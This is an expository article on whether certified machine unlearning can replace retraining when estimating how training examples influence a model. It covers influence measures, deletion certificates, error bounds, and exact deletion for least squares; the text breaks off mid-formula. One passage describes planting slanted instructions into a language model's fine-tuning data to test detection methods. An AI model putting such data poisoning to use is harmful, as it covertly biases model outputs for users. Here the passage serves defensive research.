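# Certified machine unlearning as a substitute for retraining when estimating the effect of removing training data

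## What removing training data and retraining measures, and what it costs

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers so that the model does well on a collection of examples, the training set. Training data influence analysis, also called data attribution or data valuation, is the study of how particular examples in the training set affect the finished model. Its most direct method is to leave some examples out, train again from the start, and compare the two models. This requires at least one training run per question, and researchers usually have many questions. Machine unlearning, the deletion of examples from a model after training, may avoid the need for these runs. Certified unlearning adds a proof of how close the result is to the model that retraining would have produced.

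Suppose a company's language model gives a wrong answer when a user asks for the safe dose of a drug, and twelve documents in its training data mention that drug. To find out whether the model would still give that answer without those documents, the company can train a second model with the same procedure on the rest of the data and ask it the same question. Reading the twelve documents is not enough, because the model may have learned the figure from a table elsewhere in the data.

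The twelve documents are the forget set, the usual term for the examples whose removal someone is studying or carrying out. Everything else in the training set is the retained set, and the second model is the retrained model. The company also needs a measurement, a number it can compute for both models, such as the probability of the wrong dose or the loss on a test example, a standard score of how badly the model predicts the right answer. Influence is the change in the measurement caused by leaving the forget set out of training.

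When the forget set is a single example, this is leave-one-out influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, define it for the loss L as

I(zᵢ, z_test) = L(z_test; θ₋ᵢ) − L(z_test; θ)

where θ stands for the parameters after training on all n examples and θ₋ᵢ for the parameters after training on all of them except zᵢ. A positive value means that the loss on the test example goes up when zᵢ is missing, so zᵢ was helping. The idea is old: Cook and Weisberg used it for regression models in 1982 under the name "case deletion diagnostics".

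Group influence is the same difference for a forget set of several examples, and it need not equal the sum of their separate influences. If the training data contains two identical copies of a document, and either is enough to teach the model the wrong dose, removing one copy changes nothing. Each copy therefore has a leave-one-out influence of zero, yet removing both makes the error disappear. If the model instead needs two different documents together to produce the error, removing either one corrects it, and adding up their influences counts the same correction twice. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the group effect of related examples is usually larger than the sum of their separate influences, though they also call the existing work on groups limited. Near-copies are a practical problem for language models in particular. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) reports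 that records with near-duplicates in the training set are easier to extract from a model than their influence on themselves would suggest. If the twelve documents copy from one another, testing them one at a time could therefore miss the influence of all twelve.

### Leave-one-out influence: one run per example, or far more

If training is deterministic, measuring the leave-one-out influence of all n training examples takes n + 1 training runs, one on the full training set and one for each example left out. The runs are independent, so they can go in parallel. If all n + 1 sets of parameters are stored, influence on a new test example can be measured later without further training.

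But training is seldom deterministic. It starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models, and the difference can easily hide the effect of one example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, therefore define the influence of example i on a test example as the probability that a model trained on all the data classifies the test example correctly, minus that probability when example i is left out of training. Estimating these probabilities requires repeated runs. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so a standard error of σ takes of order 1/σ² runs for each of the n retained sets, or n/σ² in total. With 50,000 examples and σ = 0.1, that is about five million runs. Even a standard error of 0.1 is coarse for effects of the size found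 in practice, since Feldman and Zhang treat an influence of 0.15 as significant.

The company's original question takes comparatively few training runs to answer because it concerns only one forget set. On the order of a hundred runs with the twelve documents and a hundred without them would give the same σ of 0.1. Even that many runs would be infeasible for a large language model, and Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that nobody outside industry can train some models even once. The company would need far more runs if it did not know which documents to suspect and had to test them all. Testing groups would take more still, since a training set of 50,000 examples contains about 1.25 billion pairs.

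### Subsampling: a fixed number of runs for all examples at once

Feldman and Zhang avoid the dependence on n by leaving out many examples at a time. They draw K random subsets, each with 70% of the training set, and train one model on each. Each example is then in the training data of roughly 70% of the models. Its estimated influence on a test example is the accuracy on that test example of the models trained with it, minus the accuracy of the models trained without it. This saves computation because every model contributes to the estimate for every training example.

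They prove a bound on the expected squared error of

1/(pK) + 1/((1 − p)K) + e^(−pK/16)/2

where p is the smaller of the share of examples drawn and the share left out, here 0.3. The size of the training set does not appear in it. With K = 2,000, which they used for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the bound works out at a standard error of about 0.05. With K = 4,000, which they used for the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-100, it is about 0.035.

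The method found effects that direct leave-one-out had missed. An earlier group had searched MNIST for single training examples with a clear influence on single test examples and found none. Feldman and Zhang attributed this to the number of runs the direct method would need. Their own search found 35 such pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. They then checked the CIFAR-100 result by retraining without the training images from the high-influence pairs. Over 100 runs, accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52% on the whole test set, but from 72.14% to 45.38% on the test images in those pairs. This is good evidence that the estimates reflect real effects. They are less reliable near the threshold. Two independent searches on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 models each, had about 82% of their pairs in common.

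Subsampling measures a slightly different effect: what an example adds to a random 70% of the data, averaged over many draws, which can differ from what it adds to all the other data. For the two identical documents, leave-one-out gives the first copy zero influence, but subsampling gives it about 0.3 times the full effect because the second copy is absent from about 30% of the draws.

The same models also can't be used to estimate the joint influence of the twelve documents, which requires some models trained on all twelve and some trained on none. A random 70% subset excludes all twelve about once in 1.9 million draws, so a set of 4,000 models would almost certainly include none trained without any of them. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that this probability decays geometrically with group size and conclude that large groups would require an exponential number of models.

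Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that is relevant to any faster substitute for retraining. They trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and retrained only that layer on each subset, which cut training time by a factor of 720. The full method had found 18,099 images whose inclusion in training raised the network's chance of labelling them correctly by at least 0.25, but the shortcut found only 38. Most of what the network had memorised was in the frozen layers, which had already been trained on the images that the procedure was supposed to leave out.

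### Shapley value: an average over every possible training set

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, treat the training examples as the players and the performance V of the trained model as the winnings. Put the n examples in a random order and add them to the training set one by one. The Shapley value of example i is the expected gain in performance at the moment when i joins:

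φᵢ = average over all orderings of [V(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − V(Pᵢ)]

where Pᵢ is the set of examples that come before i. Leave-one-out influence is the special case in which i always comes last. Of two identical documents, whichever comes first gets the credit, so each ends up with half of the full effect.

Ghorbani and Zou argue for the Shapley value on grounds of fairness, listing three conditions: an example that never changes performance gets zero, two interchangeable examples get the same value, and values add up across performance scores. They hold that leave-one-out influence fails these conditions and that only the Shapley value, up to a constant, meets them. This looks like a slip, because leave-one-out meets all three, and Hammoudeh and Lowd count it among the "semivalues", the family of measures that do. The Shapley value is unique only if the values of all examples must also sum to the value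 of the whole training set, a condition that Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) include in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. This extra condition matters to someone who wants to pay the people who supplied the data, but much less to someone who wants to know what a model would have done without twelve documents.

There is also a practical argument for using the Shapley value instead of leave-one-out. When Ghorbani and Zou used both to look for mislabelled examples, the Shapley value found them sooner in three different models. In two of those models, leave-one-out did about as well as checking examples at random.

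An exact calculation needs a model for every subset of the training set, which is 2ⁿ models. The usual approximation samples random orderings of the examples and trains a model after each addition, so each ordering takes n runs. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the estimates usually settle after order n orderings, or order n² runs. Jia and colleagues find that a proven error bound takes slightly more, order n² log n runs, and describe two ways to reduce that number. One tests random groups of examples and needs order n(log n)² runs. The other applies to models that can take in new examples without starting over. One pass through an ordering then replaces n separate runs, which reduces the total to order n log n.

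Using larger units also reduces the number of retrainings. In one experiment, Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 British health centres instead of their thousands of patients, so each ordering had 22 steps.

The table compares these counts for Feldman and Zhang's three datasets. The card-hours are estimated from the training times they report on a graphics card from 2016. Newer hardware would reduce the card-hours but would not change the ratios between the methods.

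| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples (n) | 60,000 | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |
| Card-hours per run | 0.06 | 4 | 400 |
| Leave-one-out, deterministic training: n + 1 runs | 60,001 | 50,001 | 1,281,168 |
| Leave-one-out, random training, σ = 0.1: order n/σ² | 6 million | 5 million | 128 million |
| Subsampling: K runs | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Shapley value by sampled orderings: order n² | 3.6 billion | 2.5 billion | 1.6 trillion |

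Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey gives more than 14 million images for the ImageNet experiment, but Feldman and Zhang appear to have used a smaller version of the dataset. They write that 1,462 test images made up 2.92% of their test set, which implies a test set of about 50,000. That matches the version used in the yearly recognition contest, for which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists 50,000 validation images and 1,281,167 training images. Subsampling therefore needed about 640 times fewer runs than the n + 1 otherwise required, not about 7,000 times fewer as the survey's figure would imply. The 2,000 runs still come to about 800,000 card-hours.

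### Deletion in place of retraining

An unlearning procedure takes a trained model and a forget set and returns a new model meant to resemble the retrained model. Because training is random, retraining produces a probability distribution over models. Exact unlearning produces the same distribution. Certified unlearning produces one that provably lies within stated limits, ε and δ, of the retraining distribution, and exact unlearning is the case in which both limits are zero. Uncertified unlearning has no proven bound on its distance from the retrained model.

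To estimate leave-one-out influence using deletion, the company trains its model once, on all the data, to get θ. For each document, it makes a fresh copy of the original model, deletes the document from the copy, and uses the resulting parameters in place of θ₋ᵢ in the formula. This requires one training run and n deletions instead of n + 1 training runs. If a deletion took a thousandth of the work of a training run, estimating leave-one-out influence for all 50,000 images of CIFAR-100 would take about as much work as 51 training runs. The same method works for a group such as the twelve documents, provided that the procedure can delete all twelve at once. Because training is random, the company would still need to train several original models and delete from each.

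Hammoudeh and Lowd devote three sentences to the possibility of using certified deletion instead of retraining. They write that certified deletion methods "can drastically reduce the overhead" of influence analysis by retraining, and they cite four works on unlearning. They don't estimate the overhead of a deletion, which they call "model-class specific and beyond the scope of this work". Their comparison of seven influence methods lists the running time and storage of each, but it doesn't include deletion.

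The remark is a plausible suggestion, but no calculation supports it. The thousandth in the example above is an assumption, and the true fraction may be far smaller for one class of model and close to one for another. The remark also leaves out accuracy. A certificate limits the distance between two distributions of models, whereas an influence estimate is the difference between two measurements, which is often tiny for a single example. A deletion procedure could therefore satisfy its certificate and still have an error larger than the influence the company wants to measure.

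## What a deletion certificate says about an influence estimate

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gave a definition that much of the later work on certified unlearning builds on. Its purpose was privacy. A company that deletes someone's data on request wants to prove that nobody who inspects the updated model could tell the data was ever in it. An analyst cares about the error in an influence estimate. The definition also limits that error, but too loosely for small effects unless ε is very small.

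### The definition

Let A be the learning algorithm, D the training set, x the example to delete and M the deletion procedure. Training produces A(D), deletion turns it into M(A(D), D, x), and retraining would produce A(D∖x), where D∖x is the training set without x. P is the probability over the randomness in training and deletion. Finally, let T be any set of models, such as all those that give the wrong dose of the drug. M achieves (ε, δ)-certified removal for A if, for every D, x and T,

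P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) + δ

P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) + δ

The number ε limits the ratio between the probability of a result after deletion and its probability after retraining. At ε = 0.1, neither probability can be more than 1.105 times the other, and at ε = 1 the limit is 2.72 times. δ is an extra allowance, which Guo and colleagues describe as an upper limit on the probability that the ratio limit fails. A result that never occurs after retraining can never occur after deletion if δ is zero, but it may occur as often as once in 10,000 deletions if δ is 0.0001.

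Both lines are necessary. Suppose one retrained model in ten gives the wrong dose. At ε = 1, a deletion procedure whose models never give the wrong dose would satisfy the first line but not the second. If the company checked only the first line, it would accept this procedure and overestimate how much the deleted data mattered.

Guo and colleagues wrote the definition for a single example. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (He, Yang and Chang, 2025) and the survey *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) state it for a forget set of any size, the form needed for the company's twelve documents.

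### Differential privacy is enough, but not necessary

The inequalities come from differential privacy, which is a property of the learning algorithm alone. An algorithm is differentially private if its distribution over models changes by no more than ε and δ whenever one training example is added or removed. For such an algorithm, A(D) is already within these limits of A(D∖x), so a deletion procedure that returns the trained model unchanged satisfies the definition of certified unlearning. Guo and colleagues note that if the algorithm never memorises the data, there is no need to worry about removing it. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) restates a theorem by Sekhari and colleagues that relies on such a procedure.

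Such a procedure is useless for influence analysis, because the company would compare the model with itself and find zero influence for every example. These estimates would still satisfy the certificate, because differential privacy keeps the true influences within the same limits. A method that detects nothing can therefore have a valid certificate, and the certificate is informative only about effects larger than the error it allows.

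Relying on differential privacy for a certificate can also greatly reduce accuracy, because the guarantee weakens as the forget set grows. An algorithm with a limit of ε for one document has a limit of 12ε for twelve. To support ten removals, Guo and colleagues had to train a private neural network at a tenth of the final ε. On photographs of house numbers, with a final ε of about 0.1, its accuracy was 22.7%. A network with private lower layers and a last layer built for certified removal reached 71.2%. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) works out exactly how many examples differential privacy alone can delete before accuracy suffers. That number falls as the model gains parameters, and *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) proves that a procedure designed for deletion can avoid the decline.

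A nearest-neighbour classifier can have a perfect deletion certificate without being differentially private. It stores the training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. Erasing an example from the store produces exactly the retrained model, so ε and δ are both zero, and the computation needed doesn't grow with the size of the training set. But the classifier isn't differentially private, since anyone who looks at the store can see whether the example is there. The example's influence can also be as large as possible, as erasing it can change the label of a nearby test input with probability 1. Certified unlearning can be useful to an analyst because it limits only the error in an estimate of influence, whereas differential privacy limits the influence itself.

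### Close parameters can fail the definition

A deletion procedure can fail the definition even if its parameters are always very close to those of the retrained model. Guo and colleagues show this with an example from linear regression. The training set has d examples. The input of example i is a list of d numbers with a one in place i and zeros elsewhere, and its target is the number i. The model's prediction for that input is its weight wᵢ. If training starts from zero, wᵢ stays at zero unless example i is in the training set.

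Suppose the company deletes example 3. The original model has w₃ = 3 and the retrained model has w₃ = 0, but the deletion procedure leaves w₃ = 0.001. Let T be the set of models in which w₃ is not zero. The model after deletion is always in T and the retrained model never is, so anyone who reads the weights can tell that example 3 was once in the data. The first line of the definition becomes 1 ≤ 0 + δ, which holds only if δ = 1, and a certificate with δ = 1 guarantees nothing.

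The influence estimate, however, is very accurate. On a test example with the same input and target, the squared error is 0 for the original model, 9 for the retrained model and 8.994 for the deleted one, so the estimated influence is 8.994 and the true influence is 9.

### From the certificate to an error limit

What does a certificate guarantee about a measurement? Take any set T, and let p be the probability that the deleted model is in T and q the probability that the retrained model is. The first line of the definition, applied to T, gives p ≤ e^ε·q + δ. The second line, applied to all the models outside T, gives 1 − q ≤ e^ε·(1 − p) + δ. Adding the two gives

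1 + (p − q) ≤ e^ε · (1 − (p − q)) + 2δ

and solving for the difference gives

p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

Swapping deletion and retraining gives the same limit for q − p.

This limit covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model gives the wrong dose. It also covers any measurement between 0 and 1, because the average of such a measurement equals the probability that it exceeds t, averaged over all t from 0 to 1. The models whose measurement exceeds t form a set, so the limit applies to that probability at each t and therefore to the average. Influence is the retrained model's average minus the original model's. The company can measure the original model's average directly, so all of the error from deletion is in the estimate of the retrained model's average.

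The same expression follows from work on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to guess whether an example was in the training data. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) limits the attacker's advantage, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, at each false-alarm rate. The largest of these limits is the expression derived above. *That which we call private* (2019) uses only one of the two inequalities and gets a looser limit, 0.63 instead of 0.46 at ε = 1.

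The table gives the limit for δ = 0. The last two columns apply the two inequalities directly to an average measured after deletion.

| ε | Largest error in an average between 0 and 1 | Possible retrained average if deletion gives 0.35 | Possible retrained average if deletion gives 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.13 to 0.76 | 0.004 to 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.317 to 0.387 | 0.0090 to 0.0111 |
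| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.3465 to 0.3535 | 0.0099 to 0.0101 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.3493 to 0.3507 | 0.00998 to 0.01002 |

Suppose the original model gives the wrong dose with an average probability of 0.60, which falls to 0.35 after the company deletes the twelve documents. The estimated influence is −0.25. At ε = 1, which Guo and colleagues use in several experiments, the true influence could be anywhere from −0.47 to +0.16, so the certificate doesn't show whether the documents made the error more likely. At ε = 0.1 the range is −0.28 to −0.21, which would be narrow enough for most purposes.

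Single training examples usually have much smaller effects. Feldman and Zhang's threshold of 0.15 for a significant influence corresponds to ε of about 0.3. For an effect of 0.001, ε must be near 0.002 for the certificate alone to rule out a true effect of zero, and smaller still to estimate the effect's size with any precision. When ε is small, δ adds roughly its own value to the error, so δ must also be well below the effect. Rare outcomes allow a larger ε, as the last column of the table shows. If the wrong dose appears only 1% of the time, ε = 0.1 already determines that probability to within about 0.001.

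No better general limit is possible. At ε = 1, a procedure whose models give the wrong dose 73% of the time satisfies the definition even if retrained models give it only 27% of the time. A particular procedure may be far more accurate than its certificate requires, but the company would have to check that separately, for instance by retraining for a few forget sets and comparing the results.

The limit on the error also applies only if the measurement has a known range. If the range is 0 to 50, the error can be 50 times as large as it would be for a range of 0 to 1. The usual loss for classifiers and language models has no maximum, so when δ is above zero, a rare failure with an enormous loss could change the average by any amount. The probability of a particular answer is safer to use because it always lies between 0 and 1.

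### The average effect and the effect on one model

Because the certificate compares distributions, the error limit applies to averages over the randomness of training, not to the difference between two individual models. Suppose the company's training procedure produces a model that gives the wrong dose for half of all random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in training), and the twelve documents make no difference under any seed. Retraining without the documents using a fresh seed is exact unlearning, with ε and δ both zero. But if the company compares its original model with one retrained model, the answer will have changed half the time, and the documents will appear to matter. Averaging over many seeds gives the correct influence of zero.

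This is not a drawback for Feldman and Zhang's measure of influence, which is such an average. But if the measurement is yes-or-no and its average is near one half, a standard error of 0.001 requires about 250,000 models, regardless of the certificate.

The company's question will often be about one model: would the model now in use have given the wrong dose if those documents had been left out and everything else about its training had been the same? A certificate does not limit the error of that answer. Some methods without certified deletion do have guarantees on prediction error for a fixed training run. Guo and colleagues' method can also help, though not because of its certificate. It draws its random noise once, during training, and *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) points out that its deletion step is deterministic. An analyst can therefore compare the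 result with retraining under the same noise. The proof of the certificate includes a limit on the error that remains in that comparison, which the noise then hides from an attacker.

### What the certificate compares with

A certificate holds only for the learning algorithm A in its proof. In Guo and colleagues' proof, A fits a linear model with a penalty on large weights and a random term in the loss. A company can't apply this certificate to a model it has already trained in the ordinary way. It would have to train a second model by the certified method and estimate influence in that one. An example's influence may well differ between the two models, because a strong penalty keeps the weights near zero and so reduces the effect that any one example can have.

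For some learning algorithms, no deletion procedure that uses only the trained model and the forget set can come close to retraining. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show that different training sets can produce the same model but require very different models after the same removal. For example, an algorithm that reports only the largest number in its data learns 5 from both {5, 3} and {5, 1}, but after 5 is removed, it should report 3 for the first set and 1 for the second. This limit matters less to an analyst who has the whole training set, as the company does.

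Papers on certified unlearning also differ on what the model should resemble after deletion. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) uses a general definition that covers several earlier ones. It requires only that the deletion procedure produce nearly the same distribution as some "certifying algorithm" that never sees the forget set. The certifying algorithm is plain retraining in Guo and colleagues' definition and in earlier work by Ginart and colleagues, and the papers by Zhang and colleagues and He and colleagues also compare with plain retraining. Neel and colleagues compare with retraining followed by a publishing step, which in their algorithms adds noise to the parameters.

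Sekhari and colleagues, and Koloskova and colleagues for most of their results, use a different comparison. They retrain on the retained set and then run the deletion procedure on the retrained model, with nothing left to delete. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) uses the same comparison. This kind of certificate doesn't guarantee that the unlearned model resembles the retrained one. A procedure that replaced every model with random numbers would have ε = δ = 0, because its output distribution would be the same whether or not the forget set had been in the training data.

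The company could then mistake damage from the procedure itself for influence. To separate the two, it can also run the deletion procedure on its original model with an empty forget set. Suppose the probability of the wrong dose is 0.60 in the original model, 0.40 after this empty deletion and 0.35 after deletion of the twelve documents. Only the drop of 0.05 between the two deletions comes from the documents. The error limit applies to this difference, provided that the company treats training followed by an empty deletion as its learning algorithm.

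*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) departs further from retraining. Its guarantee protects only against an attacker who can access the data the system has stored, rather than the whole retained set. This makes deletion more efficient, but the error limit above doesn't follow from the guarantee.

### What the noise is for

Privacy requires that no test can distinguish the model after deletion from a retrained one, whereas influence analysis requires only a small error in the measurements of interest. Guo and colleagues recognise this difference when they discuss older deletion methods, which aim for parameters or a training loss close to the optimum. They write that this "suffices for purposes such as quickly evaluating the leave-one-out error", though it doesn't guarantee indistinguishability. Their remark undercuts the suggestion in Hammoudeh and Lowd's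 survey that certified methods in particular are the way to estimate influence with less computation. An analyst needs a known limit on the error, which a method can have without a certificate.

Certification noise widens the gap between the two aims. In the regression example, deletion left a weight of 0.001 where retraining would have left zero. The standard way to hide a difference of size Δ, which Koloskova and colleagues use in one of their baselines, is to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation

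σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

to every parameter. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, σ is about 0.043. The noise is 43 times as large as the error it hides, and the analyst's prediction, previously wrong by 0.001, is now typically wrong by about 0.04.

A stronger certificate makes this worse. At ε = 0.002, the value needed for an effect of 0.001, σ is about 2.2, not far below the original weight of 3. The certificate is tighter because the definition compares two models that both contain the noise, which makes them hard to tell apart but also makes each a poorer guide to the data's effect. When the analyst controls the whole process, it is sensible to leave out the noise and rely on the limit on Δ. Some of Neel and colleagues' algorithms already allow this, because they keep a secret model without noise and add noise only to the published version.

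Estimating influence requires a weaker guarantee than privacy does. To limit the error in an influence estimate, an analyst needs only a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set T. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) shows how little privacy such a limit provides in one form of private training. If the distance between training with and without a record is at most 0.10, an attacker who accepts one false alarm in a thousand might still detect the record 10.1% of the time. A second limit, specific to that form of training, lowers this to at most 0.92%, but it would add nothing for an analyst who only needs averages correct to within 0.10.

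One advantage of a certificate for influence analysis is that it covers every measurement with a known range, including those nobody has thought of yet. A procedure checked only on questions about drug doses, by contrast, might do badly on other questions.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses the ideas behind the certificate to define influence itself. It starts from the problem that common influence estimates change a great deal from one training run to the next. In one experiment, swapping the first two images of the digit 1 in the training order, with everything else unchanged, substantially changed the first image's influence score.

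Averaging over many runs would remove this instability, but Panda and colleagues argue that it would also hide how the effect varies between runs. Suppose that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and has no effect in the rest. The average effects are equal. Someone who plans to retrain once should remove the first example, since removing the second will probably make no difference, but someone who plans to train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

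The paper therefore defines influence by how easily a statistical test can detect, from a measurement such as the loss on a test example, whether the forget set was in the training data. The test can mistakenly report that the forget set was absent when it was present, or present when it was absent. For each rate α of the first mistake, there is a lowest achievable rate β of the second. The curve of β against α is the "f" in the paper's title, and it contains more information than a single average.

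A whole curve per example would be awkward to rank, so they reduce it to one number. Training consists of many small steps, and they prove that, under certain conditions, the curve for a long sequence of such steps approaches the curve for telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and μ. The influence is then

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal distribution. If μ is zero, the test can do no better than guessing. If μ is 1, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the absence of the data 26% of the time, and if μ is 3, 91% of the time. The sign of μ gives the direction of the effect.

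Influence and deletion error are now on the same scale. With a certificate of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the difference between deletion and retraining at most 5.5% of the time. If a forget set has μ = 1, a test with the same false-alarm rate detects its effect 26% of the time, so that effect is clearly larger than any error the deletion procedure could have introduced.

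Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs with the forget set and hundreds without it. Panda and colleagues propose an estimate that they say needs a single run, although their algorithm also trains an auxiliary model to reduce correlations between the samples. After each pass through the data, the algorithm computes how well the loss gradients of a random batch of training examples align with the gradient of the test example, once with the forget set added to the batch and once without. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the loss fastest. The algorithm uses the two collections of numbers in place of the two distributions and searches for the threshold that gives the largest μ.

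The first experiments tested f-INE on MNIST with wrong labels on a random 20% of the digits. Each method ranked the examples by their influence on themselves, which should put mislabelled ones near the top. On average, f-INE found 13.85% more of them than TRAK, a gradient-based method, and 3.83% more than influence functions, which use gradients and second derivatives to estimate the effect of removing an example. It did no better than TracIn, an older method that also adds up gradient similarities during training. On CIFAR-10, f-INE found 10.21% more than TRAK and 14.04% more than influence functions, and again nearly tied with TracIn.

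A larger experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The model was fine-tuned on ordinary instructions mixed with 50 that had a negative slant on Joe Biden, and the same was done for abortion. Negative answers to test questions rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. When f-INE ranked the training instructions by influence on the Biden questions, the top fifth contained more than 60% of the planted ones, compared with 44% for LESS, a variant of TracIn for language models. Across three training runs, the average spread of f-INE's scores relative to their mean was 64% lower than for LESS. One planted text was a wistful story about Biden's childhood with a few cynical remarks. LESS, which compares only averages, gave it a score of 0.04, while f-INE gave it 2.64 because the gradients lined up strongly at a few points in training.

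These results are good evidence that the scores help find bad data and are fairly stable, but weaker evidence that they measure what retraining would show. Both models in the algorithm are trained on the full data, including the forget set, so none of the numbers come from a model trained without it. The theorem that links single steps to all of training gives only an upper bound on μ. The experiments test rankings and stability but don't compare the estimated μ with the value from repeated retraining, which is the quantity the definition describes.

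## Models in which a training example can be removed exactly

Exact unlearning adds no error to an average measurement, and for some classes of model it takes far less computation than retraining. Most of these models depend on the training data only through a few totals. The simplest example is an average: a program that has stored the total of a million numbers can remove one by subtracting it from the total and dividing by 999,999, without looking at the rest.

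### Least squares

Linear regression predicts a target y as a weighted sum of p inputs, xᵀθ. Least squares picks the weights θ with the smallest sum of squared errors on the training set. The solution is θ = A⁻¹b, which requires only two totals:

A = Σ xⱼxⱼᵀ and b = Σ xⱼyⱼ

Removing example i subtracts xᵢxᵢᵀ from A and xᵢyᵢ from b. The slow step that remains is to invert the new A. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard result in linear algebra, gets the new inverse from the old one:

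(A − xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + A⁻¹xᵢxᵢᵀA⁻¹ / (1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = xᵢᵀA⁻¹xᵢ

The number hᵢ is the leverage of example i. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is the amount by which the model's prediction for example i rises when that example's own target rises by 1. Multiplying the new inverse by b − xᵢyᵢ and collecting terms gives the retrained weights:

θ₋ᵢ = θ − A⁻¹xᵢeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

where eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ is the residual, the original model's error on example i.

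With A⁻¹ in memory, this update takes on the order of p² operations. Fitting the model takes on the order of np² when there are more examples than weights, so a deletion takes roughly 1/n of the work of retraining. For a million examples, that is a millionth, compared with the thousandth assumed in the earlier CIFAR-100 calculation.

Take a line through the origin, y = θx, and three training examples with x = 1, 2, 3 and y = 1, 2, 4. Here A = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and b = 1 + 4 + 12 = 17, so the slope is 17/14, or about 1.214. The third example has a residual of 4 − 51/14 = 5/14 and a leverage of 9/14. Without it, the slope is

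θ₋₃ = 17/14 − (3/14)(5/14) / (5/14) = 1

This is correct, because the other two points lie exactly on the line y = x.

The influence function leaves out the division by 1 − hᵢ because it uses the Hessian of the full training loss, which still includes the third example's curvature. It estimates the slope as 17/14 − (3/14)(5/14), or about 1.14. The Newton step uses the retained set's Hessian and gives the exact answer here, because squared error is quadratic. On a test example identical to the third training example, removal raises the squared error from 0.13 to 1, an influence of 0.87. Using the influence function's slope instead gives 0.22.

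| Example removed | Residual | Leverage | Exact slope after removal | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.21 | 0.07 | 1.231 | 1.230 |
| (2, 2) | −0.43 | 0.29 | 1.300 | 1.276 |
| (3, 4) | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.000 | 1.138 |

The second example has the largest residual, but removing the third changes the slope more than twice as much. Hammoudeh and Lowd mention several early statisticians who considered the example with the largest residual the most likely outlier. Using that rule to find the most influential example would give the wrong answer here.

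The leverages add up to the number of weights, p, so their average over n examples is p/n. In a model with 100 weights and 10,000 examples, the average is 0.01, and the first-order estimate is typically about 1% too small. The estimate is least accurate for examples with high leverage, which are often the ones an analyst is looking for. Brophy notes in *Exit Through the Training Data*, a review of influence methods and data deletion, that influence functions started out in least squares. They are least necessary there, since the exact answer takes one more division.

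The same algebra works for a group. For a forget set S of m examples, the retrained weights are

θ₋S = θ − A⁻¹X_Sᵀ(I − H_S)⁻¹e_S

where the rows of X_S are the inputs of the m examples, e_S holds their residuals, and H_S = X_S A⁻¹X_Sᵀ is an m × m matrix with their leverages on its diagonal. Removing a dozen examples together means solving one system of twelve equations. In the small example, removing the second and third points together lowers the slope by 0.214, while their separate effects add up to a drop of only 0.129.

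The formula fails when an example has leverage 1, because it then divides by zero. This happens in Guo and colleagues' regression example, where each weight depends on a single training example. Without that example, the retained set doesn't determine the weight, so its retrained value depends on its initial value. A penalty on large weights avoids this by adding a constant to the diagonal of A, which keeps every leverage below 1. The formula otherwise stays the same.

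Storage can also be a limit. With 100,000 weights, A⁻¹ has ten billion entries and takes up about 80 gigabytes. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a method by Wojnowicz and colleagues that first compresses the inputs to on the order of log n dimensions, but the resulting influences are approximate.

### Nearest neighbours and support vectors

A nearest-neighbour classifier, from which an example can simply be erased, often lets the k closest training examples vote on the label instead of relying on one. Calculating influence in such a classifier is almost as easy as deletion. The analyst sorts the training examples by their distance from the test input, which takes order n log n operations. Removing an example beyond the k nearest changes nothing. Removing one of the k nearest brings in the example at position k + 1, so the share of correct votes changes by

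(c₍ₖ₊₁₎ − cᵢ)/k

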